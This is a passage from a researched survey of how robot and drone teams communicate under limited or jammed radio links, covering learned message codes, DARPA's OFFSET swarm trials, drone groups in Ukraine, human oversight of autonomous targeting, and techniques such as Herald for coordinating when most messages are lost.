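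HetNet may need to transmit more than its codes. As printed, its formula for the attention weights uses the sender's full list $h_k$, which the receiver does not have. The sender could supply the missing information as one number for each set of weights, but one 32-bit number would double the size of a 32-bit message. The receiver could instead calculate the weights from the decoded bits, but that would change the network described in the paper. Each further round of messages also adds to the data sent.

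### Separating the message from the policy

Shorter messages can also make the policy worse. In some designs, including CommNet, a robot transmits the same list of numbers that it uses to choose its own actions. Cutting that list from 64 numbers to 8 saves bandwidth but leaves the robot only 8 numbers to represent everything it senses.

*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil et al., 2026) avoids this with a system called SLIM. One network encodes the robot's observation in 128 numbers, which go straight to the policy. A separate encoder compresses them into a message for teammates. The receiver can store past messages, labelled by sender and time, and an attention network picks out what is useful from all of them. The term $W_i h_j$ in HetNet similarly lets a robot's own information bypass the narrow channel.

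To compare methods fairly, the SLIM paper gives each one the same budget $\beta$:

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that a robot sends to, $k$ is the number of rounds per step and $d$ is the count of numbers in a message. By this measure, a robot that sends to half the team can use messages twice as long. With a broadcast radio that exchange is too generous, because one transmission takes the same airtime however many teammates use it.

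The tests were small games, including a search for a stationary prey and a road junction where cars cannot see each other. On the medium-difficulty search, SLIM needed 12.6 steps with a message budget of 64, compared with 14.1 for the best competitor. With a budget of 8, it needed 13.1 steps, about 4% more than with the full budget. At the medium-difficulty junction, it succeeded in 97.2% of trials with the full budget and somewhat fewer under the tightest limits. Most competing methods deteriorated much more as the budget shrank. Yu and Xuan also found that simply shrinking messages consistently harms coordination, and they propose a learned encoding for strict bandwidth limits.

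Canesse and colleagues trained a new model for each budget, so their curves do not show what happens when capacity changes during a mission. A decoder trained on 64 numbers has weights for 64 inputs. If the link drops to 8 numbers, the sender cannot simply transmit the first 8, because ordinary training does not put the important information first. It could send full messages one-eighth as often, but then the receiver would get nothing on seven of every eight steps, which never happened in training.

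The robots could carry several trained versions and switch between them, but they would have to switch together. A robot that missed the order would use the wrong decoder on its teammates' messages. Labeling each message with its version would at least let the receiver reject messages it cannot decode. Engineers could also vary the message length during training. Separating communication from the policy might make this easier, since they could retrain the message encoder and the network that reads the messages while leaving most of the policy unchanged, but the SLIM experiments did not test this.

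### Codes that operators cannot read

Messages in a learned code can't be interpreted without its decoder. In HetNet, the bits 1011 could make an action robot move north and have a different effect on a perception robot. If engineers retrained the team from another random start, 1011 might mean something else. An operator who had only a recording of the messages could not tell what the robots had reported.

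Messages made of unlabelled bits make failures harder to investigate. If an action robot drives away from a fire, investigators cannot tell directly from the message log whether the perception robot sent the wrong code or the action robot responded wrongly to the right one. Such messages also make it harder to supervise a mission. CSIRO Data61's supervisor had to pick out the true object reports from many false ones, which nobody could do if the reports were unlabelled bits.

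Engineers could train a second network to translate the code into a fire's position, since they know where the fires are in simulation. This would help with debugging, but the translations would be least reliable in situations missing from the simulation, which are also the ones where an operator most needs them.

Engineers could also design the message by hand. A 5 by 5 map has 25 cells, so 5 bits are enough to name any of them, fewer than the 16 in HetNet's noise tests. Dividing the 1,000 square kilometres of the XPRIZE test into squares 10 metres wide gives 10 million squares, and 24 bits are enough to identify any of them. A 32-bit message would have 8 bits left for a confidence level. HetNet's 200-fold saving was measured against lists of real numbers, and a handwritten format could save as much while staying readable. Larger messages can be readable too. *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance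 with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2018) describes two trained systems, and in one of them the aircraft build a shared map of the fire, which a person could also look at.

The argument for learned codes is that they can include information the designers did not think of, such as which areas a robot has ruled out. Seraj and colleagues argue that messages for mixed teams are hard to design by hand, but they did not compare their learned codes with handwritten ones, so their results do not show how much the learned codes gain. Canesse and colleagues cite several studies of discrete or interpretable communication, but discrete symbols are not necessarily interpretable, as HetNet's bits show.

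Messages in ordinary language are easier to read and don't have to overload the radio. "Fire at 14-22, spreading east, 80% sure" takes 39 characters, or 312 bits. If ten robots each sent a sentence that long once a second, they would use 3,120 bits per second before headers, slightly less than if each sent the 32-bit codes ten times a second. But the robots would need software to write and interpret the sentences, and an ambiguous one could send a drone to the wrong place.

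A readable message helps an operator only if the robots act on it. If they coordinate through learned codes and send sentences only for the operator, the sentences can contradict the codes without anyone noticing. Engineers can prevent this by giving the robot that acts only the readable message, though this probably reduces performance. The reduction may be small when deciding which drone goes to which fire, since a report every second or so is enough. Steering needs more frequent messages, and using learned codes there gives up less oversight, because no operator could read ten messages a second from each robot.

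## Battlefield drone groups under jamming

Military teams face the same oversight problem with far more robots. From 2018 to 2021, DARPA ran field experiments called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), in which one person directed a growing number of air and ground robots, with a target of 250. The robots worked in mock towns for up to three and a half hours at a time. The teams published measurements from these experiments, which used artificial opponents, but there are few measurements from Ukraine, where a real opponent jams the radios.

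### One operator and 174 robots

The last experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a training town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two industrial teams took part with separate systems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes Northrop Grumman's system, which had 274 robots. At its peak, one operator controlled 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, had 183 small commercial robots costing at most $3,900 each, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023).

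The figure of one operator excludes most of the crew. At Northrop Grumman, a commander chose the next move, the operator entered it, and an engineer watched for faulty robots. The rest of the crew were a field officer, eight or nine support staff and an engineer from the radio supplier. That makes 13 or 14 people, or about one person for every 13 robots.

The operator drew an area on a map and picked a tactic, such as scanning the area from above. Software split the tactic into jobs and sent them to the robots. Each robot replied with a bid based on its distance to the job, battery, condition and a few other factors, and a central program assigned the work. One opening plan sent out every available robot using just nine tactics. In the Raytheon system, the commander started a prepared plan or chose from a library of "plays". The software gave each job to the nearest suitable robots, which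 then planned their own paths.

Engineers wrote all of this coordination by hand. In the Northrop Grumman system, they defined each robot's behaviour with state machines, which are diagrams of the robot's possible activities and the events that switch it between them.

Northrop Grumman's bidding was also run by a central program, unlike the auction that CSIRO Data61's robots could hold deep underground. Taranta's group chose this design because it made the swarm's behaviour clearer to the operator and reduced radio traffic, but the operator cannot give work to a robot that the program can't reach. In an earlier experiment, the team tried a decentralised auction from another company, Heron Systems, in which robots out of contact with the operator could still take on tasks through their teammates.

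### Networks that filled up

The Raytheon team used LTE, the 4G mobile phone technology, and sent every message through its own base station. Two drones flying side by side could therefore exchange positions only if both were connected to the station. Taranta and colleagues point out that this raises the risk of collision among buildings, where a wall can cut off either drone from the station.

Northrop Grumman first used ordinary Wi-Fi access points and found large dead zones between the concrete buildings. It switched to a mesh network, which failed because the robots' standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots with so many radios transmitting and retransmitting on the same channels.

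Much of this is due to the number of messages. A team of $n$ robots sends $n(n-1)$ messages per update if each robot sends its status separately to every other robot, but only $n$ if each robot sends one message addressed to the whole group.

| Robots | Separate copies | One copy to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 8 |
| 25 | 600 | 25 |
| 174 | 30,102 | 174 |

Taranta's group wrote its own messaging software, which used group messages and did not resend routine updates. If a message that had to arrive went missing, the receiver could detect the gap in the sequence numbers and request the message again.

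### Which robots dropped out

Brown and Adams analysed the first hour of a shift on 16 November in which the LTE network had no outages. The Raytheon team had set out 91 robots, 81 of them drones, and deployed 74 of the robots, many of them more than once. Most of the drones were back at the launch area within 15 minutes. Some had finished their jobs, some had low batteries, and the defences had "neutralised" many others.

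Those defences consisted of printed markers, some with a Bluetooth device that could disable a robot at close range. A neutralised drone flew back and landed, and the team later revived it. In combat, a drone that is hit does not fly back, and a jammed one may not find its way. Bluetooth emitters on the robots also simulated electronic warfare at Fort Campbell. The experiment therefore tested how a commander copes with losing many drones quickly, but it did not test a jammed network.

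In that hour, Brown and Adams counted 241 times when traffic jams blocked a robot for up to a minute, including 195 that lasted less than 30 seconds. Very few lasted longer than a minute. Even a short wait matters to a drone that can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, because it has to hover until it finds a free path. Brown and Adams do not say how many drones returned for each reason, or how often robots lost contact behind buildings.

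In Northrop Grumman's trials, most tasks failed because the robots misjudged their position or could not find a route, not because of radio problems. The ground robots were not precise enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team mainly did reconnaissance and took little part in the later phases of the mission, which included a raid. One person can evidently send a very large group of robots to look around a town, but the trials provide much less evidence about whether one person could direct an assault.

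### How hard the commander worked

The Raytheon team also measured its commander's workload with physiological sensors and an algorithm that combined five components of workload into one estimate. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

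Adams says in Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the periods of overload lasted three to five minutes and typically came in stressful situations, such as a day with gusts of 29 miles per hour (47 kilometres per hour). When asked afterwards, the commander never reported having been unable to continue. Preparing a new play raised the workload, but starting the prepared plan hardly changed it.

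A formula that Taranta and colleagues take from earlier research shows why prepared commands matter so much. The number of robots one person can handle individually, called the fan-out, is

$$F=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}$$

where the interaction time $IT$ is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot and the neglect time $NT$ is how long that robot then performs acceptably without attention. Suppose each interaction takes 10 seconds. To handle 174 robots one by one, the operator could return to each only after 1,730 seconds, or 29 minutes, which is longer than the Raytheon team's drones could fly. One person can direct so many only by giving a single command to a large group, and only if robots with low batteries come back by themselves.

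Jamming makes it harder both to command the group and to attend to individual robots. If a command reaches only half the group, the operator has to work out which robots received it and deal with the others separately. A robot that has lost contact also gets no attention from the operator until the link returns, even if its software can't cope for that long.

The study is more encouraging about a commander's endurance than about safety. It followed one team's commander, who used that team's own system. A person may tolerate five minutes of overload, but a drone at 10 metres per second flies 3 kilometres in that time. Completing the mission also does not show that the commander noticed every robot in trouble. Northrop Grumman, which had the larger swarm, published no workload measurements.

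### What jamming takes away

A drone group can lose three things to jamming: contact with its operator, contact among the drones, and satellite positioning.

The operator's link carries commands in one direction and video and status reports in the other, and either direction can fail separately. If interference drowns out the drone's receiver, the operator may still see live video but be unable to stop the drone. The drone may still obey commands when interference drowns out the operator's receiver, but the operator can no longer see their effect. Northrop Grumman had a separate emergency channel for making all its drones land at once, but it also used radio, so interference could also block that command.

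When the links between drones fail, the group splits and may duplicate work, as robots underground could. Collisions also become more likely, since drones at OFFSET avoided them partly by sharing their positions over radio.

If interference blocks satellite positioning signals, the receiver has no position, and the software can detect that. Spoofing, which means transmitting false coordinates, is more dangerous because the receiver may keep reporting a position that looks normal. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), describes a shift towards spoofing in the war in Ukraine. Spoofing is a different problem from forged messages between teammates.

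Drones can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with the ground or by adding up their own movements, but with the second method errors accumulate. If the error is 1% of the distance flown, a drone is 50 metres off after 5 kilometres. Two such drones could be 100 metres closer together than their software calculates if they have drifted towards each other. The Raytheon team kept its robots 5 metres apart in the launch area because satellite positions could be off by that much, but that spacing would be too small for drones with these larger errors.

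Jamming pushes designers towards autonomy, because it cannot cut off a function that runs on the drone. They can move navigation on board first, then collision avoidance, then following a target that a person has picked, then dividing up the tasks, and finally picking the targets. Jamming is a reason for each step, but a mistake in picking targets has very different consequences from a mistake in navigation.

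Since 2024 many drones in Ukraine have resisted jamming without relying on autonomy by trailing an optical fibre, which keeps a person in control throughout. But Sam Bendett of the research organisation CNA says of ground robots, in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, that a cable can be damaged or cut, which disables the vehicle. A fibre also connects one drone to one operator, so a group would have to share information through the ground stations.

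### Swarmer's drone groups

The startup in that article is Swarmer, whose software runs on many makes of drone and lets them work in groups. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used it in more than 70,000 operations. A mission that used to take nine people now takes three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator.

Those people set the limits of the mission and supervise it. Within those limits, according to Kupriienko, the drones can pass targets to each other, match the type of payload to the target, search an area and send back pictures of the damage after a strike. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the groups usually had three to eight drones and that Swarmer had tested a group of 25. In early use the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network, much as Northrop Grumman's robots had done. Kupriienko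 wants to reach groups of hundreds of drones.

A crew of three for a group of three drones is still one person per drone. That may be a large saving for an army short of trained pilots, but the OFFSET teams at Fort Campbell had far more drones per person, partly because they counted only the operator. The rest of the difference may come from the work of flying against real defences, though nobody has published a comparison.

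The figure of 70,000 operations comes from the founder of the company selling the software. It does not distinguish group missions from single-drone missions, or show how many missions failed, how many met jamming, or what happened to those that did. Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to safety under jamming. Suppose 900 of 1,000 missions keep their link and 1% of those go wrong, while 100 lose it and 10% of those go wrong. Only 1.9% of all missions go wrong, but more than half of those are among the 100 that lost their link.

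Independent researchers describe a more modest role for AI in the war as a whole. In a study supported by NATO, Kostiuk's group interviewed soldiers and commanders as well as developers. They found that AI at the front mostly does narrow jobs such as recognising and following targets, correcting a route and sorting data, while people keep control of decisions to kill. The group concludes that small teams of people and machines are more practical than autonomous swarms for now, because communication and reliability are still too limited.

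### Where things stood in late 2026

Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses drone swarms and that NATO should quickly follow. Fink appears to be the Alex Fink who co-founded Swarmer, so this is partly a developer's view. A month earlier, Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) called "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, noting that people routinely apply it to Russia's large Shahed drone attacks.

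The two can both be right, because they may mean different things. A hundred drones that fly separate routes to the same city are a large attack, but they are a team only if what one finds out changes what another does. Even three drones are a team if they pass tasks to each other.

The most recent official account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), describes group flights that carry supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month.

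The ministry does not name Swarmer or any other supplier, and it does not report losses or the number of deliveries before or after. A doubling could come from the software, more drones or better weather, though a crew that no longer has to fly each drone the whole way could plausibly send out twice as many.

The ministry exaggerates when it says that flying without GPS leaves the drones "invulnerable to enemy electronic warfare". By its own description, the drones navigate using secure communications, and the operator needs a link for the last few minutes. Encryption can stop an opponent from reading or forging messages, but not from drowning them out with interference. The system seems to depend on its own radios instead of satellites, which may be much better, but the drones still need a signal near the front.

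In a demonstration in Maryland in the summer of 2026, an operator for the company Auterion chose five spots on the image of an old tank and pressed a button, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg article. Five small drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, using software to follow the target, and struck the tank one after another with chalk charges. The operator made the last human decision before this final approach, whereas in the cargo flights the software does most of the flying and a person takes over at the end.

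### Is the coordination learned?

Coordination at OFFSET was not learned. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether it is learned in the systems used in Ukraine. Swarmer stated in February 2026, when it filed to go public, that data from its missions informs its machine-learning models. Those models could recognise vehicles in camera images, estimate a drone's position or decide which drone takes which task, but Swarmer did not specify which in that statement.

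The systems' visible behavior would not require a learned coordination policy. Calculating routes that do not cross is a standard planning problem, and OFFSET's software matched robots to jobs with a written formula. In the Maryland demonstration, each drone had its own spot to follow, so it needed good image tracking and perhaps did not need to exchange messages. Training probably matters most in vision, as it did underground. Swarmer's software may still contain a learned policy, but until somebody shows that it does, its use in combat is not evidence that such a policy works under jamming.

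Whether drones follow a written or a learned rule for silent teammates matters because an army can read a written rule before a mission, but would have to test a learned one with outages like those that jamming causes. Defense One reports one lesson from a US Army exercise, that drones perform better with more sensor data from other drones and vehicles. Jamming cuts off that data, so long outages are a particular problem for groups that benefit from sharing it.

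### Does autonomy keep control or remove it?

Developers argue that autonomy keeps a mission under control when the link fails. A drone that depends on its pilot drifts, crashes or lands wherever it is, while one with its own navigation can return or carry on with what a person approved. Critics reply that this removes human control at the worst moment. Jamming is most likely near the opponent, where the drone may meet decoys, damaged equipment, people trying to surrender or civilians in an unexpected place. These are the situations designers are least likely to have foreseen and in which a person would most want to look again.

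Both sides describe the same moment, but they are partly talking about different functions. The developers' case is strong for flying. A cargo drone that can find its way without satellites is safer for everyone below it than one that can't, and no person has to hand it a decision about killing. Their case is much weaker for choosing a target, because the drone can do nothing instead. At worst the mission then fails, although soldiers who were counting on it may be harmed.

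The hard case between the two is a target that a person approved before the link failed. If the drones in Maryland flew at 20 metres per second, they needed ten seconds for the last 200 metres. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, so the scene is probably still close to what the operator saw. After ten minutes without contact, the same person could be 900 metres away, and the approval is little evidence of who is now beside the target. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, as developers can fairly point out, but it lands within a minute or two where someone aimed it, whereas a drone that searches for its target may find a different one.

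Adams has spent decades making it possible for one person to supervise more robots. In the Oregon State interview, she argues that robots must recover from unexpected events on their own if one human is to manage a hundred, and that a human must still be able to correct them for reasons of safety and ethics. These two requirements support each other when the radio link works. Under jamming, only the first can be met unless the drone stops or turns back when it reaches the limits of what a person approved. Whether a weapon must do so depends on the rules on lost communications.

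The dispute is hard to settle because there are no independent figures on how often drone groups in Ukraine fail or strike the wrong target, or on what they do after losing contact. Armies have good reason to keep failures secret, since opponents could learn from them what works. Companies also keep failures secret, for less respectable reasons. Some of the evidence may also be gone, because an attack drone usually destroys its own log and a jammed one cannot send it.

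An outside reviewer could make progress without the weapon's design by knowing, for each mission, when contact ended, what a person had approved by then, what the drone did next and what it hit. These records would show whether drones stay within their approvals during long outages, which a reviewer cannot determine from 70,000 operations without them.

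## Coordination when nine messages in ten are lost

There are no public figures on how combat drones coordinate as jamming gets worse, but researchers have measured the effect on learned teams in simulated battles. Hu and colleagues tested Herald, a module between a robot's radio receiver and its learned policy. When a teammate's message fails to arrive, Herald predicts its contents and gives the policy the prediction, a technique called imputation.

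Imputation is attractive because engineers can use a team that works on perfect links without retraining it, since training a cooperative team is slow and often fails. A good prediction also resembles the messages the policy received in training, unlike a row of zeros or an old message.

### The battles

The tests use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. The opponent is the game's hardest built-in AI that doesn't cheat. For each of five scenarios, Hu's team trained the agents with every message delivered and then froze their networks. In the tests, each message had a separate 90% chance of failing to reach each teammate, so a unit with four teammates received no messages on 66% of steps. Every method played the same 1,000 battles in each scenario.

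### How Herald fills a gap

Each message contains 32 variables with 32 possible values each, plus the unit's last action. The variables are a learned summary of what the unit has observed, so people cannot read them.

For every teammate $j$, Herald keeps a count of the steps since a message last arrived:

$$g^j_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a message arrives}\\ g^j_{t-1}+1 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

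It encodes this count together with the sender's identity, whether a message arrived, and the message itself. If no message arrived, a learned placeholder takes its place.

A tracker network then updates a memory of the whole team. In simplified form, the update is

$$M_t=\lambda_t M_{t-1}+\text{new evidence}$$

where $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory remains. The network computes $\lambda_t$ afresh at every step, so it can learn to preserve old evidence through a long gap. If $\lambda_t$ stays at 0.99, 37% of an entry remains after 100 steps. At 0.9, almost nothing does. The tracker also rotates the stored values as time passes, so the memory records how old each piece of evidence is.

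For each missing message, a predictor combines this memory with whatever other teammates sent in the same step. If one unit reports that it is retreating, a silent unit beside it may be retreating too. The predictor outputs probabilities for each variable and for the action, along with a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1. During training the real message is available for comparison, so the algorithm can measure the prediction error $\ell$ and push the score towards

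$$c=e^{-\ell}$$

A perfect prediction should get a confidence of 1, an error of 1 should get 0.37, and an error of 3 should get 0.05.

The confidence score $c$ then limits the prediction's influence. The team's frozen communication network already assigns a weight to each teammate's message. For a predicted message, Herald adds $\log c$ to the score that determines this weight, which multiplies the weight by $c$ before the network rescales all the weights to add up to one. If a unit's own information, a received message and a predicted message would otherwise have counted equally, a confidence of 0.25 in the prediction makes their weights 44%, 44% and 11%.

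The researchers trained Herald in two stages. They first recorded 240 battles with perfect links, deleted messages at random and trained Herald to restore them. They then recorded 240 more on lossy links with Herald running, because its errors lead the team into situations that never come up when every message arrives. Skipping the second stage lowered the win rate by 5.0 percentage points in the one scenario where they tested this.

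Herald transmits nothing, and in its basic form it passes on every received message unchanged, so it does not affect a team whose links are perfect. An optional part screens out forged messages. The tracker needs fairly little computation. A Transformer that looked back over the last 128 steps won slightly more battles in the same scenario, 53.4% compared with 52.5%, but needed almost 20 times as much computation per step.

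### Win rates

The table shows the percentage of battles won. In 8m, eight marines fight eight others, and in 5m_vs_6m, five fight six. The 2s3z team has two kinds of unit. In corridor, six units face a much larger group of weaker ones. In 3s_vs_3z, each unit can win a duel by retreating and firing, so the team depends less on messages. The last column shows each method's win rate as a share of the rate with perfect links, averaged across the scenarios. MATCH and MARO are earlier systems that also predict missing messages.

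| Method | 8m | 2s3z | 3s_vs_3z | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | Share of perfect-link rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect links | 81.8 | 80.8 | 93.0 | 39.3 | 57.9 | 100 |
| Herald | 79.2 | 79.3 | 91.6 | 30.1 | 52.5 | 92.1 |
| MATCH | 75.8 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 15.2 | 41.7 | 76.7 |
| MARO | 76.0 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 41.6 | 64.2 |
| Ignore lost messages | 74.3 | 61.9 | 81.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 60.1 |
| Repeat the last message | 76.3 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 55.7 |
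| Use no messages | 51.6 | 50.6 | 70.9 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Guess with the team's own world model | 36.8 | 36.0 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 31.8 |

Herald's most impressive result was in corridor, where ignoring lost messages cut the win rate from 57.9% to 13.5% and Herald restored almost all of the difference. In 8m it had little room to help, since ignoring the losses still won 74.3% of battles. Herald did worst in 5m_vs_6m, where its win rate was only 77% of the rate with perfect links. The margins of error are about 3 points or less, but they cover only chance variation between battles. Each scenario had a single trained team, and another training run might have given different results.

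### When a repair does harm

Filling gaps by repeating the last message did worse on average than ignoring them. It won a few more battles in 8m and corridor, but far fewer in 3s_vs_3z and almost none in 5m_vs_6m. At 90% loss the average gap lasts ten steps, long enough for a unit to change targets or die, and the policy cannot distinguish a repeated message from a new one.

Predictions can also do harm. In 5m_vs_6m, MARO won 8 battles out of 1,000, while the same team won 25 with no messages. Outnumbered marines usually win by concentrating their fire, so a wrong guess about a teammate's target may be worse than no guess. The worst repair used the team's world model, a network trained to predict how each unit's state develops. With it, the team won fewer battles than with no messages in four of the five scenarios.

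The comparison is somewhat unfair to MARO and MATCH, because their designers meant the whole team to train on lossy links. Hu and colleagues kept the core of each method but froze the trained team and trained only the predictor. They also tried training the agents and predictors together, but for only 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 to 500,000 for the original teams, and the win rates fell to 1% or less. The table therefore shows which method best repairs a finished team. A team trained with MARO from the start might do much better.

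MARO was also designed for a different kind of task, in which agents share their raw observations, such as positions and speeds (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022, *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A recurrent network predicts how much each value will change by the next step, and each agent adds the predicted changes to its last estimate until a real observation arrives. This is a natural way to predict positions, but the StarCraft messages consist of categories, in which value 7 is no closer to 8 than to 30, so MARO's method may suit them badly.

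On small cooperative games with two to four agents, MARO matched or beat the alternatives in most tests. But in a foraging game, a team using one of the training algorithms scored 0.44 with MARO, while agents trained without messages scored 0.55. Santos and colleagues found that MARO's performance dropped when few messages arrived, probably because the policy had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. When they hid observations at random during training and let the predictor fill them in, the score rose to 0.60. Herald's second stage addresses the same mismatch by adapting the predictor instead of the policy.

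### Longer gaps

In corridor, Hu and colleagues also tested Herald at loss rates from 60% to 97.5%. As losses rose, its win rate fell much more slowly than those of teams that ignored the gaps or repeated old messages. Versions trained at 80%, 90% and 95% loss did about equally well, so engineers may not need to know the exact loss rate in advance.

They then tested losses that come in bursts, again only in corridor. Their channel switches between a good and a bad state and tends to stay in its current state. At 90% loss, this raises from 5% to 12% the chance that a gap reaches 30 steps. Herald still worked well, although it had trained only on independent losses.

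This is some evidence that Herald can handle moderately longer gaps, but the researchers capped each battle at 400 steps, or 40 seconds at ten decisions a second. All four underground runs that Saboia and colleagues recorded included an outage longer than that.

### What a win rate leaves out

A StarCraft battle counts as won whether one unit survives or all of them do. For a rescue team, finishing a search after losing five of its six robots is worse than finishing with all six. Win rates also don't measure how close the units came to each other, and StarCraft units don't crash when they bump into teammates.

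Herald also trained on 480 battles in each scenario, against the same kind of opponent as in the test, so it had many chances to learn what a silent teammate was likely to do. Rescue robots can't practise like this in a collapsed building before they search it. Engineers could train a predictor on many simulated buildings, but it is an open question how well it would work in a real one.

The simulated link is also simpler than a real radio link. A message either arrives in time for the next decision or never arrives, so the tests do not include late messages. Late messages need separate treatment because one that arrives after 20 steps no longer describes the present but can still improve the tracker's estimate of the past.

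### Dropping messages during training

Engineers who are still training their team can simulate message loss during training. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) randomly replaced teammates' whole messages with zeros during training but always left the agent's own observation intact. When the trained agents act, the software multiplies the weights on incoming messages by $1-p$, where $p$ is the dropout rate, to compensate for more messages arriving than during training.

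Message dropout was tested in a game where six or eight pursuers have to surround two evaders on a grid. Dropping around 20% to 30% of messages during training worked best, and it improved results even when every message arrived during play. With eight pursuers, dropout made learning easier. Without it, a team trained on all the messages did worse than one trained on none, because the large number of inputs made learning difficult.

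Kim and colleagues then broke some of the links after training. The dropout team caught the most evaders when half of the links were broken, but when all of them were broken it did worse than a team that had never used messages. A policy trained with dropout still depends on messages, and no single dropout rate gave the best results both with messages and without them.

Dropout can also prevent learning. Santos and colleagues tried two other training algorithms in the foraging game and got scores of about 0.3 without dropout and 0.03 or less with it. This supports repairing a team after it has been trained.

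### Training on a model of the link

Random dropout treats every link alike, but engineers often know something about when links fail. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* puts this knowledge into the training simulator, for example as a rule that links depend on the distance between agents. The simulator labels each message as intact or damaged, and the reward becomes

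$$\tilde r=r+\alpha I_{\text{intact}}-\beta I_{\text{damaged}}$$

Each $I$ estimates how strongly the agents' actions depend on messages of that kind, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Agents therefore gain reward for using intact messages and lose it for acting on damaged ones.

In a chase game, a team trained on perfect links scored 75.9 when every message arrived and only 1.5 on the worst link. The loss-aware team scored 134.7 on perfect links and 138.0 on the worst. Much of its lead must come from generally better training, since it was far ahead even on perfect links. A team trained with ordinary 20% dropout tolerated message loss nearly as well, with its score falling only from 70.3 to 68.7.

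These scores should be read with some caution because their standard deviations are often as large as the differences between methods. The baseline without communication also scored 5.2 with a perfect link and 71.2 with the worst one, although link quality should not affect agents that exchange no messages.

Results improved further when messages were lost in the same pattern in training as in the test. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the score rose from −127.6 to −98.0 on a moderately bad link. This is useful for a warehouse, where engineers can measure the radio links, but rescuers cannot measure the links in a collapsed building in advance. Developers could instead train rescue robots on a wide range of plausible links, including ones that fail for minutes at a time.

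### Predicting the moments that matter

A predictor has limited capacity, and ordinary training gives equal importance to every step it sees. Many of those steps are random experiments or mistakes from early in training, which the finished agents would never repeat. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, changed MARO's training to give more weight to steps that turned out well. The weight of each step, before rescaling, is

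$$w=\max(0,\,1+\lambda A)$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the team's action was than its usual performance, and $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the one in Herald's tracker, was 1 in their tests. A step with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.5, one with −0.5 gets 0.5, and anything at −1 or below gets no weight.

The benefit varied greatly between games. In one, an agent knows where the target is but not its own position, while its partner sees both agents but not the target. With no messages, standard MARO scored −102.6 and the new version scored −37.5, recovering 83% of what standard MARO lost compared with perfect communication. In a navigation game with four agents, the new version recovered only 30%. It brought no gain in two other games, mostly because standard MARO already did about as well without messages as with them.

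Kafadar and colleagues tested at most four agents and only random, independent message losses. Their weighting may also make a team less safe, because a predictor trained mainly on successful steps learns least about what a teammate does when it is doing badly. A rescue team most needs accurate predictions when a robot is stuck or has fallen.

### Plans that need fewer messages

Another approach is to choose a joint plan that depends little on communication. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, calculated such plans from a known model of the world, without learning. In their example, two robots have to reach targets beyond some mountains. They can take turns through one short valley, which requires constant messages, or use separate valleys, one of which passes a lake that a robot could fall into.

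When contact fails, each robot simulates its teammates. It moves the simulated teammates according to the shared plan and its model of the world, then picks its own action as if they were real. If contact returns, it replaces their simulated positions with the true ones.

The imaginary teammates work well if the robots' paths depend little on each other. Karabag and colleagues measure this dependence with the total correlation,

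$$C=\sum_i H(X^i)-H(X)$$

where $X^i$ is the path of robot $i$, including its actions, $X$ is the combined path of the whole team, and the entropy $H$ measures unpredictability. If the robots act independently, the individual entropies add up to the joint one and $C$ is zero. If they take turns in a valley, knowing one robot's path makes the other's easier to predict, so the joint entropy is lower and $C$ is positive.

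The team's probability of success after losing contact, $v_{\text{lost}}$, then has a guaranteed minimum:

$$v_{\text{lost}}\ge v_{\text{full}}-\sqrt{1-e^{-C}}$$

Here $v_{\text{full}}$ is the probability with full communication. The loss is at most 10 percentage points for $C=0.01$ and 31 for $C=0.1$. At $C=0.7$ the guarantee allows a loss of up to 71 points, so it is of little use.

The bound holds however long the outage lasts, even if the timing of the link failure depends on the robots' positions. It therefore covers a robot that loses its link when it turns a corner in a mine, a case that tests with random message losses do not cover.

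In simulation, the plan with separate valleys had a 0.97 probability of success, with or without messages. A plan that assumed perfect communication reached 0.99 with messages and 0.82 without. If contact either lasts the whole mission or never exists, the plan with separate valleys is better whenever the chance of no contact is above about 12%, which is probably true of most underground missions.

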